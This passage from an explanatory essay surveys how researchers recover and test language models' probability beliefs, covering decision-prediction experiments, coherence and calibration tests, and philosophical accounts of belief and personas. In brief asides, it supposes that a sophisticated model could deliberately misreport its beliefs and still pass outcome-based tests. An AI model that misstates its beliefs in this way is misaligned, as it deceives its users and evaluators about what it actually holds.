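The researchers fitted the equations on about 80% of the cases, including some used to decide when to stop fitting. For each remaining case, they estimated z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also estimated z from the decisions and used it to predict the probability answers. They scored the predictions by concordance, which is the percentage of pairs of cases that the predictions rank correctly, among pairs in which the model's actual answers differed. Guessing would score 50%.

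For capable models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs correctly and explained 60% to 90% of the variance in the answers. Weaker models scored much lower, and predictability generally rose with overall capability.

Ranking is a forgiving test, though. An elderly patient with diabetes will come out above a healthy 20-year-old on almost any question about kidneys, so the answers would be correlated even if each prompt used its own scale. The transfer tests are harder. They use one equation for all three framings, with the threshold t taken from the prompt:

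log-odds of "yes" = α + β × (log-odds of z − log-odds of t).

Smolin and Wilder fitted this equation on two framings and tested it on the third, then did the same with domains, then changed both at once. For the most capable models, the ranking stayed close to perfect and the predictions explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variance. The main weakness was in predicting Werewolf decisions from probability answers alone, using equations fitted on the other two domains. Accuracy fell much further for weaker models in all the transfer tests.

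The fitted thresholds help explain why. GPT-5.6 Terra's were close to the ones stated in the prompts, but weaker models had different thresholds for framings that should be equivalent. They often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to follow a rule with the same stated threshold, which could be a form of risk aversion. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models still have degrees of belief but don't hold them directly as probabilities. If so, a "yes" at a stated threshold of 20% doesn't show that a weaker model puts the probability above 20%.

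The best models' written probabilities alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all their other answers, measured by how far concordance exceeds 50%. For example, if those answers rank 90% of pairs correctly and the written probability ranks 87% correctly, the share is 0.37 / 0.40, or about 93%. A user of a strong model can therefore get most of the information from one question.

Every decision prompt asked for reasoning first, and 12 of the 13 decisions reduce to estimating a probability and comparing it with a threshold. The results may therefore mainly show that capable models arrive at a similar estimate each time and can follow a rule. That is useful to know, but the results are weaker evidence about decisions in which nobody mentions probabilities or costs.

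Older models did much worse when they had to bet against a market. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for the probabilities of events on Metaculus, then showed them the market's probabilities and asked them to bet. No model bet on the side its own probability favored in more than 79% of cases, and the GPT models bet on the other side more often than not. The prompt described the market as fair, so the models had some reason to move towards its price. But a forecaster whose probability moves from 0.30 only part of the way to a price of 0.60 should still bet against the event. Each model bet similarly under two different instructions about what to maximize, so its bets followed some pattern other than the one its stated probabilities implied.

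### When reasoning changes the belief

A model's belief can differ from one conversation to the next. Smolin and Wilder traced about half of the variance in two models' probability answers to the reasoning that preceded them. Their reasoning prompt didn't ask for a number, so that the model couldn't just repeat one. This design follows *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), which measures the effect of partial reasoning by generating the rest many times.

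In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder had the models write 20 pieces of reasoning per case and asked all 16 questions after each. They then used some of the answers to predict others. Predictions were generally better, sometimes by a lot, when both sets of answers came after the same piece of reasoning, but answers given after one piece still helped predict answers given after another. The belief therefore seems to depend partly on the model in general and partly on the particular conversation.

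Answers that follow different reasoning can be incoherent when combined, even if the answers within each conversation are coherent. Suppose an optimistic piece of reasoning leads to 0.70 for L and 0.85 for "L or C", and a pessimistic one leads to 0.50 and 0.65. A tester who takes L from the optimistic conversation and "L or C" from the pessimistic one gets 0.70 and 0.65, which is impossible because "L or C" can't be less probable than L. The tester can recover the belief in one conversation by saving the reasoning and asking every question after it, or recover the model's typical belief by averaging each answer over many pieces of reasoning.

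A model can reason at length without changing its belief. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used a probe to track DeepSeek-R1's confidence in each option as it reasoned about multiple-choice questions. On one question, the measured confidence in one answer was over 90% before the written reasoning began and didn't change while the model went through all four options three times. On another question, about Python, confidence reached 90% only after the model had considered each option.

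### Whether the stated probability leaves something out

A model's stated probability can predict its decisions even if those decisions also depend on other information. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by comparing decisions with outcomes. If the stated probability reflects all the information the model has about an event, its decisions should contain no further information about whether the event happens.

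Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 0.30 probability of being ill, and in separate conversations diagnoses 40 of them as ill.

| | Ill among the 40 it diagnosed | Ill among the other 60 | Ill in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions add nothing | 12 (30%) | 18 (30%) | 30 |
| Decisions add information | 20 (50%) | 10 (17%) | 30 |

In the second row, the model could partly distinguish the sick patients from the healthy ones, but its stated probabilities did not separate them. Those probabilities are perfectly calibrated in both rows, so a calibration check can't detect the problem. Recalibrating can't fix it either, because it changes every 0.30 to the same new number.

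Yamin and colleagues ran this test on four medical tasks with Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning. They ran each of the 200 cases per task five times, and the models could decline to make a diagnosis. The decisions contained information about the outcomes beyond the stated probabilities in all 16 combinations of model and task. To measure how much, they predicted the outcomes from the stated probability alone and then from the probability and the decision together. The table shows how much adding the decision reduced the squared error.

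| | Heart disease | Infant colic | Fever | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4% | 6.3% | −0.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9% | 6.9% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.4% | −3.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6% | 11.1% | 5.0% | about 30% |

Only eight of these reductions were clearly above zero. The failures were largest for Llama and for heart disease, where every model's decisions added something.

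Some of the extra information may come from noise in the stated numbers. If a model rounds 0.27 and 0.33 to 0.30 but decides on the unrounded figures, its decisions will contain information that the stated number lacks. Smolin and Wilder's results are consistent with this. When they replaced the single stated number with the z inferred from all 16 answers, the remaining association between decisions and outcomes was below 5% in relative terms for highly capable models. But they studied different models and tasks, and z had an advantage because they inferred it partly from the decisions they were testing.

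Yamin and colleagues also checked that decisions move in the right direction as the stated probability rises. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations. Only Llama on fever clearly violated this condition. The other six were compatible with decisions that sometimes stay the same as the probability rises.

Yamin and colleagues prove that these two conditions are all that anyone can test from stated probabilities, decisions and outcomes without assuming what the model's preferences are. If both hold, some roughly rational agent that really believed the stated probabilities could have produced the same data. They describe a pass as closer to failing to disprove that the model believes its stated probabilities than to proving it, since a sufficiently sophisticated model that deliberately misreported its beliefs could also pass.

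A model can even pass this test while breaking the laws of probability. For example, a program could divide the number of letters in a question by 100, report the result as its probability, and say "yes" whenever that number is above 0.5. Its decisions depend only on the reported probability, so they contain no further information about the outcome, and a higher probability can only change a "no" to a "yes". But its probabilities for an event and its opposite would almost never add up to 1. The test doesn't detect this because it only checks how each probability relates to a decision.

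Yamin and colleagues found a similar separation in real models. They asked the models for the probability of a disease directly, and then for the probabilities needed to calculate it by the rule of total probability. The direct and calculated figures typically differed by much more than they did for a simple statistical model trained on the data. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this consistency test.

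### Bad beliefs and bad choices

A poor decision can come from a wrong probability or from a failure to act on the right one. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separate the two by using problems with a known correct probability and stated costs:

total excess cost = cost of the wrong belief + cost of not acting on the belief.

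Suppose unnecessary treatment carries a loss of 2 and a missed illness a loss of 8, so treating is better when the probability of illness is above 0.20. The correct probability is 0.30, but the model states 0.15. The expected loss is 0.70 × 2 = 1.4 with treatment and 0.30 × 8 = 2.4 without it. The stated probability implies not treating, so the wrong belief adds a loss of 1.0. If the model treats the patient anyway, its total excess loss is 0 and the second term is 0 − 1.0 = −1.0. A negative second term suggests that the model based its decision on a different probability from the one it stated.

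With reasoning on, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors on the simplest problems, and most of their losses on harder ones came from wrong probabilities. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 chose the better action only 87% to 90% of the time even when the prompt supplied the probability, so a held-out decision from a model in that mode is weak evidence about its beliefs.

Better beliefs don't necessarily lead to better choices. Across eight models in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), longer reasoning reduced losses from poor inference by 10.9 percentage points, but reduced losses from choosing uninformative actions by only 3.0 points.

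A model's decision doesn't reveal a probability when nobody states the costs, since it might recommend screening because it assigns illness a high probability or because it assigns missed cases a high cost. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the costs that best explain a model's decisions given its stated probabilities, then checks whether those costs predict how the decisions will change when the prompt supplies the correct probability. All the models tested had trouble describing their own implied costs and adopting costs that the prompt specified, so a tester should state the costs and check that the model uses them.

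### One number per question is not a joint distribution

Smolin and Wilder's results concern one event at a time. Each case has its own z, and the equations don't connect the z of one event with the z of another. In one of their Werewolf games, two werewolves are hidden among the six players whose roles the model doesn't know, so the probabilities that each is a werewolf must add up to 2. If a model gave each player 0.50, the total would be 3, but its votes and bets could still agree perfectly with each 0.50. All 16 prompts in a case are about the same player, so they can't reveal the contradiction.

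For the same reason, one latent number may not be enough for several events, even if adding a second doesn't improve the predictions. With 20 events, a separate z for each gives 20 numbers, but a joint distribution can have more than a million. The 20 numbers don't determine how the events depend on each other, which a planner often needs to know.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) treats the answers to all questions as events in one shared probability space, so a model's confidence can be tested for consistency across questions. For example, a correct answer to a two-step question requires a correct second step, so a model's confidence in its answer to the whole question shouldn't exceed its confidence in the second step when it is given the answer to the first. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model broke this rule on 31% of questions.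 Matta and colleagues measured confidence by how often 16 repeated answers agreed, and they acknowledge that this measure, rather than the model's beliefs, could have caused the violations.

Stated probabilities have the same problem. On 48 of the 100 stock-days in Andrews and Sarkar's stock experiment, GPT-OSS-120B's answers allowed a profit of at least 0.001 per unit staked. Testing each probability against a matching decision would not have revealed this.

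A decision can test a joint distribution if it depends on a combination of events, as the supplier's does. If the two launches were independent, with the same probabilities of 0.575 and 0.475, exactly one firm would launch with probability 0.504. Spending 55 to earn 100 would then be a mistake, but it is worthwhile under the recovered distribution. A decision that depended only on L would be the same under both distributions.

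### Accepting or rejecting a distribution

1. Hold out answers of a different kind from those used to build the distribution. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), rankings fitted to seven models' choices predicted 94% of held-out choices of the same kind, yet the paper reports a gap between those rankings and the models' behavior. If the distribution comes from stated probabilities, hold out decisions, including some that depend on two or more events.
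2. Write down the predictions before asking the model anything new.
3. Compare the errors on held-out probabilities with the variation between wordings of the same question. Errors of about that size are acceptable. If the errors are clearly larger, or no smaller than those of a distribution that treats the events as independent, reject the distribution as a description of the model.
4. For decisions, state the costs and use several thresholds on both sides of the predicted probability. With a prediction of 0.60, the model should say yes at 0.45 and 0.55 and no at 0.65 and 0.75. If it consistently switches somewhere else, supply the probability in the prompt and ask again. If it still switches in the wrong place, the problem is in how it decides.
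5. Among events with similar probabilities, check whether the model's decisions help to predict the outcomes. If they do, the distribution is missing something the model knows. This takes hundreds of cases.
6. Score the distribution on outcomes with a proper scoring rule, and compare it with the model's uncorrected answers and with historical frequencies. Include combinations of events. Even 100 independent events with a probability of 0.50 leave a standard error of 5 percentage points, so a handful of outcomes settles very little.
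7. Repeat the outcome check for each subject separately. As Matta and colleagues point out, calibration on a whole set of questions guarantees nothing about its parts. A model that is always 70% confident is calibrated overall if it is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 50% on the rest.

| Held-out answers and decisions | Outcomes | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Good predictions | Good predictions | Use the distribution both to anticipate the model and to plan |
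| Good predictions | Poor predictions | Use it to anticipate the model, but not to plan |
| Poor predictions | Good predictions | Use it as a forecast, but don't attribute it to the model |
| Poor predictions | Poor predictions | Reject it, and ask directly about the events that matter most |

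## When the result may be called the model's belief

A distribution can predict a model's answers and decisions without being its belief. One argument holds that a language model has no beliefs about probabilities for anyone to recover:

1. To believe something is to have it stored before anyone asks.
2. A language model computes its probabilities only when someone asks.
3. Therefore the model had no such beliefs before the questions.

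The premise that a belief must be stored is too strong even for people. Most readers believe that giraffes don't pay income tax, though few have considered it. They work it out from other things they know, so quickly that it seems natural to say they believed it all along. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, borrow an analogy from Parikh in which a customer who only wants a book to arrive quickly doesn't care whether the seller had it in stock or printed it to order.

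The argument against calling the result a belief is stronger if it drops storage and requires only that the model would give the same probability however someone asked. Many models fail that requirement, but so do people. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, describes Lucille, who can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music* but says "Yes, of course" when someone asks whether the name was Gretl. Neither a low nor a high probability for "Gretl" before anyone asked would explain both her failure to name the child and her confident yes.

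Nobody would conclude that Lucille has no beliefs about the film, but Lucille's replies are consistent with each other. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance of a blockade or quarantine of Taiwan and an 88% chance of neither, which add up to more than 100%. The improved argument therefore counts against saying that Gemini believed any particular number about Taiwan, but it leaves open what Gemini believes about events on which its answers agree.

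### Three accounts of belief

On representational accounts, a belief is an internal state that represents the world and helps to produce behavior in the right way. Evidence for such a state has to come from inside the network and include interventions. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* comes close to this standard for an artificial task. The researchers found the probabilities of hidden states in the activations of six open models, then altered the part of the activations that their probes had identified. The models' predictions stayed about as good as before, while control interventions made them much worse.

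Dispositional accounts identify a belief with a pattern of tendencies to answer and act. Elga and Rayo apply this view to probabilities. They hold that someone can believe to degree 1/3 that it will rain without having a mental sentence about rain tagged with "1/3". Attributing such a belief requires evidence that the pattern is stable across wordings and stakes. Goldstein and Levinstein considered both internal representations and dispositions to act, and judged the evidence on dispositions inconclusive.

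Interpretationists hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Testing whether a latent number predicts held-out decisions applies this standard. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) lists accuracy, predictive power and tractability among the interpretationist criteria. The last two help answer the objection that the standard is too easy to meet because we can also predict a thermostat by supposing that it wants a warm room and believes the room is cold. Attributing beliefs to a thermostat adds little to its wiring diagram, but it makes prediction much easier when the alternative is to trace billions of calculations.

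Whether a corrected answer counts as the model's belief depends on the account of belief. The model answered 0.60 for a launch by the first firm, and least squares changed this to 0.575. If beliefs are dispositions and the model reliably answers 0.60, then its belief is 0.60, and 0.575 is an improvement on it. A representationalist would want to know whether anything in the network corresponds to 0.575, which the correction does not test. An interpretationist could accept 0.575 as the belief if the corrected distribution, with some allowance for errors in reporting, predicts the model's behavior better than any equally simple alternative.

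One way to avoid this dispute is to use the philosopher David Chalmers's term "quasi-beliefs", which he applies to language models in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. As the blog post *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) explains, Chalmers defines quasi-belief the way interpretationists define belief, but only as a stipulation. The term leaves open whether the state is a real belief. It also doesn't settle which probability the model quasi-believes, so the problem of conflicting answers remains.

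### Four criteria for a belief inside the network

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four criteria for counting a model's internal representation as a belief. For each criterion, the table gives an example of a feature that could meet it without being a belief. The examples for accuracy and coherence come from their paper.

| Criterion | What it requires | What could pass this criterion alone |
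|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right where the model should know the answer | "True and easy to verify online" |
| Coherence | It obeys logic or probability, survives rewording, and covers combinations of statements | "Most Westerners believe it" |
| Uniformity | One method of reading it works across subjects | "The sentence contains a negation" |
| Use | The model relies on it as it would on a belief | "The prompt is in French", which affects the output but isn't an opinion about the statement |

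Accuracy is on the list because true beliefs should help explain why language models perform so well. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, but reasonableness is harder to test and explains less of the models' success. Their accuracy tests need settled facts, so they exclude future events. For forecasts, one could establish accuracy on settled questions and rely on uniformity to extend the reading to open ones, or wait for many outcomes and score the forecasts with a proper scoring rule.

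Uniformity is partly a matter of convenience. If a model represented "A and B" in later layers than A alone, a method that read each from the right layer could still count as uniform. Use is the hardest criterion to check because the effect of a belief depends on what the model is trying to do. An honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs, but they would write very different things.

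All four criteria come in degrees, and the paper sets no threshold for meeting them. It also leaves open how beliefs should change over time. For a reconstructed distribution, coherence should be measured on the answers or activations before they are corrected.

### When a model ought to be coherent

Norms of rationality don't apply to a toaster, so it isn't irrational for lacking coherent beliefs. In *Are language models rational?*, Thomas Hofweber and three colleagues ask whether language models are like the toaster or like a person who contradicts themselves. Their answer depends on how the models are trained. They argue that truth is the standard of correctness for belief. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that one is a chef.

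A model trained only to predict text has a different standard. Its internal states need only help predict the next token, even when the text is false. Text from the internet also contradicts itself, so a model that learned it faithfully might assign more than 50% probability to both a statement and its negation. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such a model generally has no beliefs and is not required to be coherent.

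Further training that rewards truthful answers can change this by giving the internal states the function of being accurate. The theorem on proper scoring rules then gives a reason to be coherent, since for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set scores better whatever happens. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this step, since human raters reward what they believe to be true. Training on forecasts scored against real outcomes would connect the states to the truth more directly.

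Herrmann and Levinstein are wary of inferring how a system works from what it was trained to do. Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet people track the truth in many areas because it helps. Hofweber and colleagues could accept that a text predictor tracks the truth and still deny that falsehood is a defect in it. A user who wants accurate forecasts has a reason to correct incoherent ones whether or not the model violated a norm of its own.

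The two accounts also treat an incoherent model differently. Hofweber and colleagues define the strength of a belief as the probability of assenting divided by the probability of either assenting or dissenting. If a model says "yes" or an equivalent with probability 0.45, "no" with 0.15, and otherwise avoids the question, its strength of belief is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. This definition doesn't require the strengths for an event and its negation to add up to 1. On their account, a model with 0.75 for both has beliefs but is irrational. By Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, the same contradiction is evidence that the measured quantity isn't a belief.

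Even for a model trained to be truthful, it is hard to tell whether incoherent probabilities reflect a failure of rationality or faithful learning of contradictory text. Hofweber, Hase and colleagues trained a model from scratch on partly synthetic text, controlling the amount of contradiction in it. The model's probabilities appeared to track the incoherence of the text.

### Several coherent states in one mind

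The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. In Egan's reconstruction, Lewis would have pointed north according to his belief about the street when he was on the street, and according to his belief about the railway when he was on the train, because he used a different mental map in each place. Egan and others call such a mind fragmented. It has several states, each coherent on its own, that guide behavior in different situations.

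Elga and Rayo represent a fragmented mind with an access table. Each row pairs a situation, such as a type of question, with the information or probabilities available in that situation. Lucille's table would have "no relevant information" in the row for naming the child and "Gretl" in the row for confirming the name. A language model whose answers depend on the kind of prompt might have such a table instead of a single probability distribution.

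Merging the rows can create a belief that appears in none of them. A compromise between Lewis's maps would have both the street and the railway running diagonally, and would predict the wrong direction for north in both places. The same can happen with probabilities. Suppose a model treats the two product launches as independent but gives different probabilities in financial and engineering prompts:

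| | P(L) | P(C) | P(L and C) | P(C given L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial prompts | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Engineering prompts | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

In the averaged distribution, learning that the first firm will launch lowers the probability of C from 0.50 to 0.32, although it has no effect under either kind of prompt. The averaged distribution is coherent and might forecast well, but the dependence between the launches comes from the averaging.

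If the answers differ only because of random noise around a common value, averaging them estimates that value. To check this, a tester can fit one distribution for all prompts and a separate one for each kind of prompt, then see which approach better predicts answers not used in the fitting. The kinds must be reasonably broad, because an access table with a row for every possible wording would fit any behavior without explaining it. Elga and Rayo therefore recommend rows narrow enough to account for the subject's behavior but broad enough to describe it systematically.

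### Whether the distribution belongs to the analyst

The strongest objection to reconstruction is that the result depends on choices the model never made. An analyst selects the events, the weights and the distance, and different selections turn the same answers into different distributions. The model gave 0.60 for L, 0.50 for C, 0.20 for "L and C" and 0.80 for "L or C". Here are seven ways to make these coherent:

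| Method | P(L) | P(C) | Both launch | Exactly one launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.575 | 0.475 | 0.225 | 0.600 |
| Binary KL | 0.570 | 0.469 | 0.220 | 0.599 |
| Least squares, triple weight on "L or C" | 0.570 | 0.470 | 0.230 | 0.580 |
| Ignore the answer for L | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.600 |
| Ignore the answer for C | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.600 |
| Ignore the answer for "L and C" | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
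| Ignore the answer for "L or C" | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.700 |

If each of these is a legitimate reconstruction, it seems arbitrary to call any one of them the model's belief.

One reply is to stop claiming that the corrected distribution is the model's belief. Elga and Rayo distinguish a realist approach, on which there is a fact about which access table a person has, from a "modeling" approach, on which a table is a theoretical device to be judged by its usefulness. A planner can take the modeling approach to a corrected distribution without losing anything. But someone who wants to say that a model lied has to make a claim about what it believes, because lying means asserting what one doesn't believe.

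Another reply is to report the range. The three methods that use all the answers give a probability of exactly one launch between 0.58 and 0.60. A supplier who breaks even at 0.55 would make the same decision under all three. If the analyst may also discard any one answer, the range widens to 0.50 to 0.70, and the decision could go either way.

If we keep the word "belief", it is most defensible to attribute to the model only what every reasonable method agrees on. In all seven rows, L is at least as probable as C, at least one launch has a probability of 0.80 or more, and neither launch makes the other more likely. The rows differ on whether one launch makes the other *less* likely, because the launches are independent in the row that ignores "L and C". This leaves a set of distributions, which is a familiar way to describe a state of mind. Elga and Rayo also prefer sets of probability functions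 to single ones.

The analyst also chooses which methods are reasonable, but evidence can constrain that choice. If the model still gives about 0.20 for "L and C" when the question is reworded, and answers similar questions accurately, the analyst has little reason to discard that answer. The analyst can also fix the list of methods before seeing any answers.

The objection weakens as the answers become more coherent. Every distance and every set of weights leaves a coherent set of answers unchanged, so the choice of distance could hardly matter for a model like GPT-OSS-120B in the stock experiment. The objection still applies fully to questions nobody asked the model. If the model gives only P(L) = 0.575 and P(C) = 0.475, its answers are coherent, but the 0.273 for both launches comes from the analyst's decision to maximize entropy.

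### The model, the conversation or the persona

A trained model learns from many writers who disagree. This makes it harder to say that the model itself holds a belief, although it is the obvious candidate because its weights contain whatever it learned about the world. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) illustrates the problem with an invented encyclopedia whose authors hold different sets of beliefs. A small network trained on 10,000 of its documents produced texts that, taken together, fit no coherent set of beliefs. Real documents also contradict each other, but each is mostly consistent within itself.

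This suggests looking for beliefs in a single conversation. Chalmers attributes quasi-beliefs to a "thread", which is a conversation together with its memory, even if the service switches to another model partway through. Beckmann and Butlin argue that a different mind takes over at the switch, because the new model can't use the old one's cached activations and has to compute its own from the transcript. The switch is also a practical problem, since it can change a probability when there is no new evidence.

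A persona is a third candidate. Beckmann and Butlin define personas as stable characters with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits, such as the helpful assistant that companies train their models to play. They cite work by Lampinen and colleagues in which the activations that mark a claim as true depended on the current persona. Ordinary role-play seems shallower, since they also cite research by Sturgeon and colleagues in which asking a model to play a historical figure left its representations of truth largely intact.

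Beckmann and Butlin also tested how a persona persists. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to describe itself as conscious, and edited only the cached activations for its own earlier replies, moving them towards the assistant persona. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a "language model" every time with it, although the text of the conversation was the same. The experiment is preliminary and concerns self-description, not forecasts, but it suggests that a persona in one conversation depends on activations carried over from earlier replies.

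Answers from different personas can contradict each other even if each persona is coherent, just as answers given after different pieces of reasoning can. What counts as a change of belief also depends on what holds the belief. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a belief shift as a difference between what a model says or does without a context and what it says or does after the context has accumulated, through deliberate persuasion or tasks such as reading. Such a shift means that the model's answers are unstable if the belief belongs to the trained model, but it may be a proper response to what the model has read if the belief belongs to the conversation.

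A tester should decide whose beliefs to measure before collecting answers. Answers from fresh conversations with no special role mostly reflect the default assistant at the start of a conversation. To find out what the trained model tends to believe, the tester needs to vary the contexts and personas and look for what stays the same. Someone who has worked with a model for hours and is about to act on its advice needs to know the beliefs in that conversation. They should make copies of the conversation and ask each question in a separate copy.
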